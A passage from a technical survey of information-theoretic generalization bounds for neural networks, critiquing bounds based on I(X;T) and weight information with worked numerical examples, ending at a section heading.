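The bound for a fixed encoder is nearly a special case of the Xu–Raginsky bound. If the encoder is fixed, T has K values and there are two labels, training chooses only a table of K bits. Then I(S;W) is at most K ln 2 nats and the Xu–Raginsky bound is at most √(K ln 2 / 2n), which is the result of the earlier count without its confidence term. That count fails when the encoder is also trained, because it includes only the table and leaves out the information about the training data in the encoder's weights.

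The next table uses n = 50,000, 2⁴⁰ equally likely inputs, labels chosen by coin flip, and δ = 0.05. The two bounds depend on different quantities.

| Network | I(X;T) in bits | I(S;W) in bits | Expected gap | Input compression formula | √(I(S;W)/2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit rule set before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Encoder stores the training labels | at most 1 | about 670,000 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 2.2 |
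| Weights never trained, T is a copy of X | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3,316 | 0 |
| One-bit rule, with the training set copied into idle weights | 1 | 2,050,000 | 0 | 0.008 | 3.8 |

In the untrained network, I(X;T) can be as large as possible even though the weights have learned nothing and I(S;W) is zero. In the label-storing network, I(X;T) is small and I(S;W) is large. Therefore, neither quantity bounds the other in general.

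The last row shows a weakness of I(S;W). *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) notes that weights can hold information about the training set without using it to make predictions, and partly for this reason aims for bounds based on the prediction function. Lyu and colleagues point out that I(S;W) can also be infinite when training is a deterministic function of the data, and that it is very hard to estimate for objects as large as a training set and a network's weights. They build on Steinke and Zakynthinou's 2020 conditional version, which counts only the information needed to tell each training example from an unused one, so it never exceeds one bit per example.

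### Attempts to derive one quantity from the other

Since I(X;T) is easier to control during training than I(S;W), it would be useful to replace one with the other in the Xu–Raginsky bound. Zhang, Zhang and Tao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning*, tried this for networks that estimate a camera's movement from its images. Write Ŷ for the prediction, which here is six numbers describing the movement. Their Lemma 1 assumes that Ŷ depends on X only through T, and that Ŷ is a one-to-one function of the input and the weights. It concludes that

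I(X;T) ≥ I(X;Ŷ) = I(X;W) + H(X|W) ≥ I(X;W).

Their Theorem 1 then bounds the expected gap by √(2σ² I(X;T)/n), times a factor that shrinks as the network gets deeper.

The lemma depends entirely on the one-to-one assumption, which is much stronger than it looks. The middle expression, I(X;W) + H(X|W), equals H(X), so the lemma requires I(X;T) to be at least H(X), its maximum possible value. Whenever the assumption holds, the representation keeps all the information in the input, so there is no compression that could tighten the theorem's bound.

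If T has one bit and the inputs have 40, the lemma's assumption fails, and so does its conclusion. For the label-storing encoder, I(X;T) is at most 1 bit, but the weights carry hundreds of thousands of bits about the training set. The lemma still fails if X is a single training input, because the weights carry about 12 bits about each one. For a representation with two values, a corollary of the theorem bounds the generalization gap below 0.003 at n = 50,000, but the actual gap is 0.5.

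Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption "can be conservative". They reply that the network can take features from a pretrained model instead of raw data, and that the set of possible predictions is large for regression and for classifiers that output probabilities. A one-to-one map requires a large set of predictions, but that is far from sufficient, because the six numbers would have to identify the exact images and every weight in the network.

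They also present their bound as tighter than that of Vera and colleagues, partly because it lacks the factor 1/p(x_min). But without some restriction on the encoder, a bound for learned representations needs a term of this kind, so its absence is a reason to suspect the proof. The experiments do not depend on the lemma, but the theorem cannot explain the improvement they found. On held-out driving videos, adding the bottleneck reduced the average translation error from 0.0658 to 0.0607 metres and the rotation error from 0.0942 to 0.0869 degrees.

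A similar step appears in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Integrated Sensing and Communication with Finite Learning Capacity* (Rostami Ghadi, López-Martínez and colleagues, 2025), a study of wireless systems that use one signal both to send data and to sense their surroundings. A learned module compresses the transmitted signal X into a representation T, with I(X;T) limited to a fixed number of bits. An appendix introduces the generalisation gap through the Xu–Raginsky bound. It then states that S → X → T is a Markov chain and that, by the data processing inequality, I(S;W) therefore scales proportionally with I(X;T).

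The weights do not appear in this chain, so the inequality does not constrain I(S;W). It also does not establish proportionality, only that one quantity is no larger than another. The chain is also wrong for a learned encoder. If X is a new input, independent of the training set, the chain implies that T is independent of the training set too, even though the encoder that produces T was trained on that set.

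A correct application of the data processing inequality starts from the fact that the training set can affect the representation of a new input only through the weights. This gives

I(S;T|X) ≤ I(S;W).

The weights limit what T can reveal about the training set, so limiting the information in T does not limit I(S;W). In the label-storing example, I(S;W) grows at least in proportion to n while I(X;T) stays at or below 1 bit, so no constant multiple of I(X;T) can bound I(S;W) for all sample sizes. Rostami Ghadi and colleagues use the step in their Theorem 3, which subtracts a multiple of the generalisation error from the achievable performance. Their other two theorems do not involve a training set, so the mistake does not affect them.

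## Bounds that add the information used to train the encoder

A small I(X;T) limits what the decoder can learn but places no limit on an encoder trained on the same examples. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore add a second term, the weight information of the encoder alone. Write W_e for the encoder's weights. Without its constants, their bound on the generalisation gap is

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(W_e;S)) / n].

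Neither quantity is in an exponent, so increasing the information about the input from 10 to 40 bits seems to make its contribution to the bound only four times larger, whereas the same increase multiplies the numerator of the input compression bound by 2³⁰. Whether this improves on the input compression bound depends on the constants.

### The theorem for a fixed encoder

Their Theorem 1 covers an encoder fixed before training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

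gap ≤ G₃ √[(I(X;T|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n] + G₁ / √n.

They summarise it as a gap of order √((I(X;T|Y) + 1)/n), treating the three G's as constants that grow at most logarithmically with n.

The older argument counted decoders, and K values of T allow 2^K of them. Kawaguchi and colleagues track how often each value of T occurs in the training set instead. A decoder has a fixed loss on each pair of a representation and a label, so its gap depends only on how far the training frequencies of these pairs differ from their true probabilities. If all the frequencies are accurate, every decoder has a small gap, and there is no need to count decoders. The proof has four steps:

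1. Take one label y at a time. Call a value t typical if log₂(1/p(t|y)) exceeds the entropy H(T|Y=y) by no more than some margin. Each typical value then has probability at least 2^−(H(T|Y=y) + margin). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so there are at most 2^(H(T|Y=y) + margin) typical values.
2. Choose the margin so that all the atypical values together have probability at most γ/√n, where γ is any fixed positive number. They contribute the term G₁/√n.
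3. For a typical value whose joint probability with the label is p, the training frequency falls short of p by more than √(2p ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. A union bound over all typical values adds the logarithm of their number to ln(1/δ). That logarithm is about H(T|Y=y) ln 2.
4. Multiply each shortfall by the decoder's loss on that value and add up the results. The sum produces G₃.

The third step removes the exponential because the proof uses only the logarithm of the number of values, but the fourth step can bring it back by adding up one error for every value.

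The margin replaces the earlier proof's assumption that inputs have infinitely many components. Kawaguchi and colleagues treat an input as a function of its label and m hidden variables. The margin is c√(m ln(√n/γ)/2), where c is the most that log₂ p(t|y) can change when one hidden variable changes. With 784 hidden variables, c = 1 bit, n = 50,000 and γ = 1, the margin is 46 bits. In the earlier example with one common input and 2⁹² rare ones, a single hidden variable can change the logarithm by about 99 bits. The margin is then about 160 bits, so even the rare inputs count as typical.

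Working label by label also replaces I(X;T) with I(X;T|Y). The number of typical values of T for a label depends on the entropy of T within that label, and for a deterministic encoder the average of these entropies is H(T|Y) = I(X;T|Y). An encoder can reduce this superfluous information to zero without losing the label. I(X;T|Y) is smaller than I(X;T) by I(Y;T), which is at most 3.3 bits for ten classes, so the difference matters little when T keeps hundreds of bits.

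### What the constant contains

The appendix defines the constant in front of the square root as

G₃ = max over y of Σₜ ℓ(g(t), y) √(2|Y| p(t|y)),

where the sum runs over the typical values, g is the trained decoder and |Y| is the number of classes. With finitely many possible inputs, G₃ cannot grow without limit as n increases, which justifies calling it a constant. It can, however, grow with the number of values of T. If K values are equally likely and the decoder is wrong about all of them for some label, the sum has K terms of size proportional to 1/√K, so G₃ is proportional to √K. Under the square root this is a factor of K, or 2^I(X;T|Y), divided by n, as in the input compression bound.

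The table below uses the earlier hard case of 50,000 examples with coin-flip labels, where G₃ is about √K. The values of T are equally likely, so c = 0 and we can take γ close to zero, which removes G₁.

| I(X;T\|Y) in bits | √((I(X;T\|Y) + 1)/n) | Theorem 1 with its constants | Input compression bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.016 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
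| 15 | 0.018 | 3.1 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 17 | 0.019 | 6.5 | 1.14 | 0.42 |

The short formula is smaller than the actual gap in every row, so it is not a bound without the constants. With them, the bound holds but is looser than the exponential formula it was meant to improve.

A lookup table makes the difference more extreme. Let T be a copy of X, uniform over 2⁴⁰ values, and let one coin flip per value fix its label permanently. The decoder stores the labels of n = 10⁶ training examples and answers 0 for every other value. Its training error is 0, but it is wrong on about half of new examples, so the gap is 0.5. Since H(T|Y) is 39 bits, the leading term with unit constants is

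√[(39 ln 2 + 1) / 10⁶] ≈ 0.005,

which is about 95 times too small. The theorem's actual constant is far larger than 95. For the label 1, the decoder is wrong about nearly all of the 2³⁹ values, and G₃ is about 2^20.5, or 1.5 million. The full bound is then about 8,300, for a gap that cannot exceed 1. It falls below 0.5 only at about 2.6 trillion examples, more than twice the number of possible inputs, by which time the table has seen 90% of them.

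A better proof could reduce these numbers, but the constant would still depend on the number of values. With n = 2⁴⁰ examples, about 37% of the inputs are still missing from the table and the gap is 0.18, while the leading term is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Any valid constant must therefore be at least 36,000 for this problem, and each additional bit in T multiplies this minimum by about 1.4.

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) raised this objection in general terms in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*. They point out that the sum in G₃ has roughly 2^H(T|Y) terms and suspect that G₃ can grow at the same rate. The square root inside each term limits the growth to 2^(H(T|Y)/2), and the lookup table reaches that limit. G₃ can therefore grow exponentially, as they suspected, but with half the exponent.

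Kawaguchi and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. Their Proposition 2 multiplies the squared loss on each value of T by the value's probability and sorts the products from largest to smallest. If the products fall off at least exponentially, G₃ has a bound that does not depend on the number of typical values. Such a falloff is plausible for a network that makes most of its mistakes on a few common representations. In the lookup table, the products are the same for nearly all 2³⁹ values of a label, so the proposition gives no useful bound.

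G₃ also depends on the decoder's loss on values of T that never appeared in training. Because √p is never smaller than p, G₃ is at least √(2|Y|) times the expected loss on the typical values of the worst label. G₃ is therefore small only if the network already does well on new data, which is what the bound is supposed to establish. Someone who has only the training set must assume the maximum loss on every unseen value, and G₃ can then be as large as √(2|Y|K).

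### Adding a learned encoder

Theorem 2 allows the encoder to depend on the training set:

gap ≤ G₃ √[((I(X;T|Y) + I(W_e;S)) ln 2 + G₂′) / n] + G₁′ / √n.

The proof extends Theorem 1 with another union bound. The random draw of the training set gives a probability distribution over trained encoders. Kawaguchi and colleagues discard the least likely encoders, whose total probability is at most δ. At most 2^(H(W_e) + r) remain, where r corrects for how unevenly the probability is spread. These encoders are fixed in advance, so Theorem 1 applies to each, and the union bound over them adds H(W_e) + r bits to the numerator. Their Proposition 3 shows that r does not grow with the number of possible encoders for several distributions in which the probability falls as a power of an encoder's rank.

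The proof counts typical values separately for each encoder, so the bound contains I(X;T|Y) for the encoder that training produced, rather than the largest I(X;T|Y) among all encoders it might have produced.

The additional term accounts for the encoder that stores training labels. Its weights hold about 670,000 bits of information about 50,000 examples. With G₃ = 2, the theorem gives a bound of about 6, which is vacuous but is no longer smaller than the actual gap of 0.5.

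Sefidgaran and colleagues object that the theorem's constants conceal two entropies. The proof first obtains H(T|Y) and H(W_e), and then splits them:

H(T|Y) = I(X;T|Y) + H(T|X,Y),
H(W_e) = I(W_e;S) + H(W_e|S).

The theorem states the bound in terms of the mutual informations and includes H(T|X,Y) and H(W_e|S) in G₂′, as the appendix shows. The bound is therefore actually in terms of H(T|Y) + H(W_e).

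The distinction matters when the weights or T are random. Suppose an encoder has a million 32-bit weights, all set at random and never trained. I(W_e;S) is zero, and so is the Xu–Raginsky bound if the decoder is fixed too. But H(W_e) is 32 million bits, which alone makes the square root about 21 at n = 50,000. Similarly, random noise in T reduces I(X;T|Y) without reducing the bound. The bound needs some such term because a decoder can use the noise in T to memorise labels, as in the earlier example with a billion random numbers.

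Kawaguchi and colleagues state that the bound depends on H(T|X,Y) and that this term is zero for a deterministic encoder. For training, they propose instead treating the random seed as fixed. H(W_e|S) is then zero, and the untrained weights in the example become a constant with no entropy. They acknowledge that modelling the seed as random can lower I(W_e;S) but raises H(W_e|S), so the choice cannot reduce the bound arbitrarily.

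However, fixing the seed can make I(W_e;S) very large. The weights are then a function of the training set, so I(W_e;S) = H(W_e). If every training set leads to different weights, H(W_e) equals the entropy of the training set, which is n times the entropy of one example, and this n cancels the n in the denominator. For 40-bit inputs that determine their labels, the square root is then at least √(40 ln 2) ≈ 5.3 for any n.

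Sefidgaran and colleagues also object that I(W_e;S) need not stay bounded as n grows, because both the training set and the algorithm's output change with n. Theorem 2 does not assume that it stays bounded. The theorem keeps I(W_e;S) as a separate term, and Kawaguchi and colleagues give the simple rate √((I(X;T|Y) + 1)/n) only for a fixed encoder. The objection therefore does not show an error in Theorem 2, but it does mean that the theorem does not guarantee that the gap shrinks as 1/√n. The bound goes to zero only if I(W_e;S) grows more slowly than n and G₃ does not grow too quickly.

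Kawaguchi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. A later paper, *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025), starts from an encoder–decoder bound of this form and applies it to language models, with the question as X, the model's written reasoning as T and the answer as Y. A model that samples its reasoning can write many different texts for one question, so H(T|X,Y) may be large. The proof therefore bounds the combined entropy, H(T|Y) = I(X;T|Y) + H(T|X,Y), rather than the mutual information alone.

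### Choosing where to cut the network

Theorem 2 holds for all layers at once, so one can use the layer with the smallest bound. At deeper layers, I(X;T|Y) stays the same or falls, by the data processing inequality, while I(W_e;S) stays the same or rises, because the encoder includes more trained weights.

If the network is cut at the input, the encoder does nothing, so I(W_e;S) is zero and T keeps all the information in X. If it is cut at the output, the whole network is the encoder. The I(X;T|Y) term then disappears because there is no decoder, leaving a bound of the Xu–Raginsky type, based on the information all the weights contain about S.

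Kawaguchi and colleagues report estimates for a 56-layer network trained on 15,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They cut the network at five points.

| Cut | I(X;T\|Y) | I(W_e;S) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (input) | 57,783 | 0 | 57,783 |
| 2 | 17,790 | 3,714 | 21,504 |
| 3 | 15,429 | 948,900 | 964,330 |
| 4 | 7,695 | 2,124,700 | 2,132,400 |
| 5 (last hidden layer) | 5,330 | 5,824,400 | 5,829,700 |

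The sum is smallest at the second cut, where the representation has lost more than two thirds of its estimated information and the encoder has few trained weights. At the last hidden layer, the encoder term is about a thousand times the representation term. A small I(X;T|Y) in a late layer is therefore a poor guide to the value of the whole bound.

These figures are useful for comparing layers but not as literal numbers of bits. The mutual information between a sample of 15,000 images and anything else cannot exceed log₂ 15,000 ≈ 13.9 bits. The estimates are thousands of times larger because they come from a loose upper bound, computed after adding noise to the activations. Taken literally, even the smallest sum gives a square root of about 1.0 before multiplication by G₃, which is too large to guarantee anything about the error rate. In the experiments, the sum tracked the gap better than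 either term alone, but this result concerns only the ranking of networks.

*Deep Regression Representation Learning with Topology* (2024) interprets Kawaguchi and colleagues as showing that any valid and general information bottleneck bound must contain both I(X;T|Y) and the encoder's information about the training set. The label-storing encoder shows that I(X;T|Y) alone is not enough, but a valid bound on the gap can omit I(X;T|Y), as Theorem 2 does when the cut is at the output.

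### Binning an infinite mutual information

Both theorems assume finitely many inputs and finitely many encoders, as on a digital computer. If inputs are instead treated as continuous, a deterministic network with smooth, strictly increasing activations such as the sigmoid can have an infinite I(X;T|Y), which makes the bound useless.

The paper's Corollary 1 handles this case by binning, which means rounding the values in T to a finite set before passing them to the decoder. The rounded network has finite mutual information, so the theorems apply to it. If rounding never changes the loss on an example by more than C, then

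gap of the original network ≤ bound for the rounded network + 2C.

The factor of 2 arises because rounding can change both the expected loss and the training loss by up to C.

To bound C, suppose that moving T by a distance d changes the loss by at most L·d. Bins with a radius of at most ε/(L√n) then give C = ε/√n. For L = 10, ε = 1 and n = 50,000, the radius is about 0.00045 and the extra term 2C is about 0.009. A layer with one unit whose value lies between 0 and 1 needs about 1,100 bins, so its rounded value has at most about 10 bits. With 100 such units, the same radius requires about 11,000 bins per unit, and the rounded layer has at most about 1,345 bits. The square root in Theorem 1 is then about 0.14, but G₃ could be as large as about 2⁶⁷³.

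The corollary corrects for the arbitrary choice of bin width in many measurements of compression. A researcher who reports only a binned mutual information can make it smaller by choosing wider bins. In the corollary, wider bins also increase C, which acts as a penalty. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a similar result for adding Gaussian noise to T, where the penalty is proportional to the size of the noise and to L.

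The condition on C is hard to meet for the error rate. If rounding moves a small share of inputs across a decision boundary, their loss can change from 0 to 1. The corollary requires the limit to hold with probability one, so C is then 1 and the bound is vacuous. The corollary works for a bounded loss that changes gradually with T, or for a network whose inputs all stay away from the boundaries.

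Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, repeat the criticism that bounds of this kind are vacuous in most reasonable settings, and add that they are known to be vacuous when T is a deterministic function of the input. The claim about deterministic T is correct for the original theorems when inputs are continuous, because the mutual information is then infinite. Binning makes the bound finite, but in the 100-unit example it can still be far larger than 1.

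## Deterministic networks, where the mutual information is infinite or constant

A bound based on I(X;T) can predict overfitting only if I(X;T) is finite and differs between networks that overfit and networks that do not. Both conditions rarely hold in a deterministic network. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;T) is infinite for almost any weights. If the inputs take finitely many values, I(X;T) almost always equals the entropy of the input, whatever the network has learned.

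### One neuron with a continuous input

Let X be a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and let a single neuron with weight w compute T = tanh(wX). If w is nonzero, T determines X exactly because tanh is strictly increasing, so T also determines the first k binary digits of X. These digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X;T) is at least k bits. Since k can be arbitrarily large, I(X;T) is infinite. This is true whether w is 0.001 or 1,000, so training could change I(X;T) only by setting w to exactly zero.

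I(X;T) can be infinite even when the map from X to T is not one-to-one. If T = tanh(X₁ + X₂), many pairs of inputs share each value of T, so T loses information about the pair. But T still varies continuously, and the entropy of its first k binary digits grows without limit as k increases. The inputs determine all these digits, so I(X;T) is infinite.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved this for whole networks. Their theorem requires that at least part of the input distribution has a density that is continuous on a closed and bounded set. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs, must satisfy one of two conditions:

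- It has a continuous and strictly positive derivative, like tanh and the sigmoid.
- It changes distances by a factor that stays between two positive constants. An example is the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers by a fixed factor and leaves positive numbers alone.

I(X;T) is then infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions, such as all-zero weights, have zero volume in the space of possible weights.

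The proof is based on how fast the entropy of a rounded variable grows as the rounding becomes finer. Rounding d independent continuous numbers to m levels each gives about d log₂ m bits, and d is the dimension of the variable. An input with N continuous coordinates has dimension N. Multiplying by almost any weight matrix gives a dimension equal to the smaller of the previous dimension and the number of units in the layer, and the permitted activation functions do not change it. The dimension of T is therefore at least the width of the narrowest layer so far, which is at least 1. For a known input, T is a single point. As the rounding becomes finer, the entropy of the rounded T therefore grows without limit while its entropy given X stays at zero, so their difference, the mutual information, is infinite. This holds even for a layer of two units fed by 784 pixels. If only 1% of the inputs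 come from the continuous part of the distribution, the dimension is smaller but still positive, so I(X;T) remains infinite.

### Finitely many inputs

Digital images have finitely many possible values, so their entropy H(X) is finite, and I(X;T) = H(T) cannot exceed it. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that with such inputs, I(X;T) equals H(X) for almost all weights if the activation functions are strictly monotone. Two inputs get the same representation in a layer only if their difference cancels exactly in every unit's weighted sum. The weights that cause this for a given pair of inputs have zero volume, and there are only finitely many pairs.

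Their one-neuron example has four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the neuron must separate 3 from the others. Training raises the weight w from zero and sets the bias near −2.3w, so T is about tanh(w(X − 2.3)). The table gives I(X;T) in bits for four equally likely inputs. The "exact" column uses exact arithmetic, the next two store T in the common computer formats, and the last adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01, as Goldfeld and colleagues did.

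| w | Exact | 64-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In exact arithmetic, the information jumps to 2 bits as soon as w moves away from zero and stays at 2 bits as w grows. At w = 7, the three lower inputs produce values within 0.00000003 of −1, but these values still differ, so T determines the input.

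For a training set of n distinct inputs, the empirical I(X;T) is log₂ n unless the network maps some of them to the same representation. Amjad and Geiger conclude that I(X;T) is a piecewise constant function of the weights. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Goldfeld and colleagues found nearly constant values in a convolutional network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Even after they rounded each unit's activation to one of two values, the entropy of every layer stayed close to log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits throughout training.

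A constant value makes the input compression bound useless. If I(X;T) = log₂ n, then 2^I(X;T) = n, and the formula gives about √½ ≈ 0.71 for any large training set. An untrained network, a well-trained one and one that has memorised random labels all get 0.71. Using the true distribution makes the bound even larger, because H(X) is usually much larger than log₂ n. For an input with 100 bits of entropy and 50,000 examples, the formula gives about 3.6 × 10¹².

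### ReLU units that merge inputs

The theorem does not cover the ReLU activation function, max(0, x), because ReLU maps all negative numbers to 0. I(X;T) can therefore be finite in a ReLU network, but only under strict conditions.

Let X be uniform between 0 and 1 again, and let T = max(0, X − 0.999). This unit maps 99.9% of the inputs to 0. The remaining 0.1% can be recovered exactly from T, to infinitely many digits, so I(X;T) is still infinite. It becomes finite only if the threshold rises to 1, where T is always 0 and I(X;T) is 0. In general, a deterministic T can have finite I(X;T) only if its distribution is entirely discrete.

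Two ReLU units can achieve this without losing the label. Suppose X is uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 0.4 for one class and from 0.6 to 1 for the other, and let

T = max(0, X − a) − max(0, X − a − 0.1).

This function is 0 up to a, rises to 0.1 over a short ramp and stays there. If a is between 0.4 and 0.5, the ramp lies in the gap between the classes, so T has two values and I(X;T) is 1 bit. If a is 0.39, the 1.25% of inputs between 0.39 and 0.4 fall on the ramp, so I(X;T) is infinite. The classes remain perfectly separable in both cases.

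Kawaguchi and colleagues use this construction to prove their Proposition 1, on finite I(X;T|Y) for continuous inputs. They take two groups of inputs a positive distance apart. A large enough ReLU network can output at most 1/8 on one group and at least 7/8 on the other, and a ramp between these levels turns its output into exactly two values. The argument extends to any finite number of separate groups.

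The proposition is worded more strongly than its proof supports. It states that, for a given ReLU network, infinitely many continuous distributions make I(X;T|Y) finite, but the proof starts with a distribution and builds a network for it. As worded, the proposition is false for some networks. If a layer has the two units max(0, X) and max(0, −X), subtracting the second from the first recovers X, so I(X;T|Y) is infinite for every continuous distribution.

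Kawaguchi and colleagues add that trained networks behave like their construction, citing neural collapse, the tendency of each class's representations to gather around a single point late in training. But the representations must coincide exactly for I(X;T) to be finite. If they are spread continuously within a cluster, I(X;T) is infinite however narrow the cluster is.

### Why digital arithmetic does not solve the problem

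A computer stores every number with limited precision, so every mutual information is finite, as Kawaguchi and colleagues point out. They conclude that all their bounds are therefore nontrivial, but a finite bound can still exceed the largest possible generalization gap.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, stored with 8 bits per colour value, can have up to 24,576 bits of entropy. If an injective encoder kept all of them, the square root in Theorem 1 of Kawaguchi and colleagues would be about 0.58 for 50,000 examples, before multiplication by the constant G₃, which can be very large. Photographs have less entropy than this maximum, but an injective encoder has I(X;T|Y) = H(X|Y) whatever its weights. The mutual information term therefore cannot help rank networks with injective encoders by how much they overfit.

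Limited precision merges some representations, but which ones depends on the number format. At w = 7, the neuron in the table keeps 1.5 bits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.81 bits in 32-bit arithmetic, although it separates the two classes equally well in both. Merging becomes less likely as layers get wider, because two inputs merge only if their rounded values match in every unit. A layer of 128 units with 32-bit values has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states.

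### When the label is a function of the input

The information bottleneck has a separate problem when every input has only one correct label, as in most image classification. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, studied the bottleneck curve, which gives the largest attainable I(Y;T) for each limit on I(X;T). I(Y;T) cannot exceed H(Y) or, by the data processing inequality, I(X;T). If the label is a function of the input, the curve rises along the diagonal I(Y;T) = I(X;T) until both equal H(Y), then stays flat.

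To show that the diagonal is attainable, Kolchinsky and colleagues define a representation that copies the label with probability α and otherwise outputs 0. It depends on X only through Y, so its information about X equals its information about Y. Varying α from 0 to 1 covers the whole diagonal. Suppose cats have label 0, dogs have label 1, and both are equally common. At α = ½ the representation has 0.31 bits of information about both the input and the label, which is optimal for that amount of compression, but it is just a perfect classifier whose answer is replaced by "cat" half the time. The flat part also has trivial solutions, such as the label plus a copy of the whole input that is included only some of the time. Being on the optimal curve is therefore no evidence that a representation has extracted useful features.

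The usual way of moving along the curve, maximising I(Y;T) − β I(X;T) for different values of β between 0 and 1, also fails. In the earlier example of four cats and four dogs, sorting by species scores 1 − β, sorting into pairs of the same species scores 1 − 2β, and merging everything scores 0. Sorting by species therefore scores highest for every β strictly between 0 and 1. In general, no representation can score more than (1 − β)H(Y), and T = Y attains this maximum for every β. All points on the diagonal tie at β = 1, and all those on the flat part tie at β = 0. Changing β therefore does not control the amount of compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring I(X;T) in the objective. A point on the diagonal with r bits then scores r − βr², which is highest at r = 1/(2β), so different values of β select different points.

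Their third caveat is that the layers of an accurate classifier can differ in compression but hardly at all in prediction. If the last layer has nearly H(Y) bits about the label, every earlier layer must have at least as many, and none can have more than H(Y). This contradicts the proposal that successive layers give up some information about the label in return for a simpler representation.

These problems remain when the labels are slightly noisy. If the relation between X and Y is within ε of deterministic, the deviations from the deterministic case are of order −ε log ε, or about 0.07 bits for ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Each input usually occurs only once in a training set, so its label there is a function of the input even if the true labels are random. An encoder that stores the training labels is therefore exactly at the corner of the empirical curve, and one that has learned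 the true rule falls below the curve if noise has changed some of those labels.

These caveats apply to noisy and finite representations as well, so they remain even if one makes I(X;T) finite.

### Adding noise or changing the quantity

Goldfeld and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use. I(X;T) is then finite and varies with the weights, because the noise hides small differences between representations. On handwritten digits, their deterministic network made 50 validation errors on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1 left the number at 50 or 51, but 0.2 raised it to 86 and 0.5 to about 2,200. Even when the noise is too small to noticeably increase errors on this task, I(X;T) depends on the amount of noise, and it returns to H(X) or infinity as the noise shrinks to zero.

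One can also leave the network deterministic and add noise or rounding only when calculating the mutual information. This changes the quantity being measured, and Amjad and Geiger warn that the noise must match the scale of the representation. Dividing all values in a layer by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the calculated information if the size of the noise is fixed.

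Another replacement is the information between the input and the predicted class. It is always finite, but with ten classes it cannot exceed 3.3 bits, however much the network overfits. Amjad and Geiger argue that methods that train networks with a bottleneck objective work at least partly because of such changes to the objective, which is otherwise either infinite or has no useful gradient. Most of the changes reward geometric compression, in which each class forms a tight cluster.

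### Noise that networks already have

Many networks already use a kind of noise called dropout, which multiplies each unit's value by a random number during training. In the standard binary version the number is 0 or 1, so some units switch off. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that with binary dropout and continuous inputs, I(X;T) is still infinite unless the dropout patterns almost surely block all information, in which case it is zero. A layer of 100 units, for example, has at most 2¹⁰⁰ dropout patterns, so not knowing the pattern can remove at most 100 bits from an infinite amount of information.

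Continuous dropout multiplies each unit by a random number from a continuous distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean 1. The noise on a unit is proportional to the unit's value, so when the layer's values before the noise, f(X), are close to zero, the noise almost disappears and the noisy values T determine f(X) very precisely. For this reason, the 2023 theorem requires that, for each unit, the average of log |f(X)| over the inputs for which the unit is not zero be finite. Adilova and colleagues constructed an input distribution, concentrated extremely close to zero, for which this average is minus infinity. They also proved that the condition holds for ReLU networks if the input has a bounded density and a bounded range.

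Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, extended the result to analytic activation functions, meaning functions that equal a convergent power series around every point. These include tanh, the sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The theorem guarantees that I(X;T) is finite under these conditions:

- The network before the noise is deterministic, has finitely many layers and units, is not identically zero, and has activation functions that are not constant.
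- The input is continuous, with a bounded density and a compact support, meaning that all inputs lie in a closed and bounded set.
- The noise components are independent of one another once X is known, and they have bounded second moments and bounded differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables.

The noise may depend on the input. Later layers also have finite I(X;T), by the data processing inequality.

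The proof must show that log |f(X)| does not average to minus infinity around the inputs where f is zero. For an analytic function, these inputs form a set of lower dimension than the input space. The Łojasiewicz inequality guarantees that |f(x)| near this set is at least a constant times some power of the distance r to it. The average therefore reduces to integrals of log r times a power of r, which are finite. In the simplest case, f(x) = x with x between 0 and 1, the integral of ln x is −1.

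The theorem guarantees that the information is finite but gives no numerical limit, and the same case shows that it can be large. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1 and T = X·D, where D is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Then I(X;T) is at most 1.15 bits for σ = 0.5 and between 6.0 and 6.3 bits for σ = 0.01. Three such units with σ = 0.01 and independent inputs have at least 18 bits in total, which is enough to make the input compression formula vacuous for 50,000 examples.

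Continuous noise also makes the term H(T|X,Y) infinite in the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues (their Theorem 1). With a computer's limited precision, the term is finite but large.

Continuous dropout is also less common than binary dropout, as Adilova and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper. Most networks use dropout only during training. After training, the encoder is deterministic again and its I(X;T) is infinite or constant, yet the bound is supposed to predict how this trained network performs on new data.

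## Expressive and invertible networks, where the mutual information ignores what was learned

Even when noise, rounding or a finite set of inputs makes I(X;T) finite, it depends only on which inputs T distinguishes. The generalisation gap depends on how T arranges the inputs and which labels the training data attached to them, and I(X;T) measures neither.

### Simple and scrambled codes

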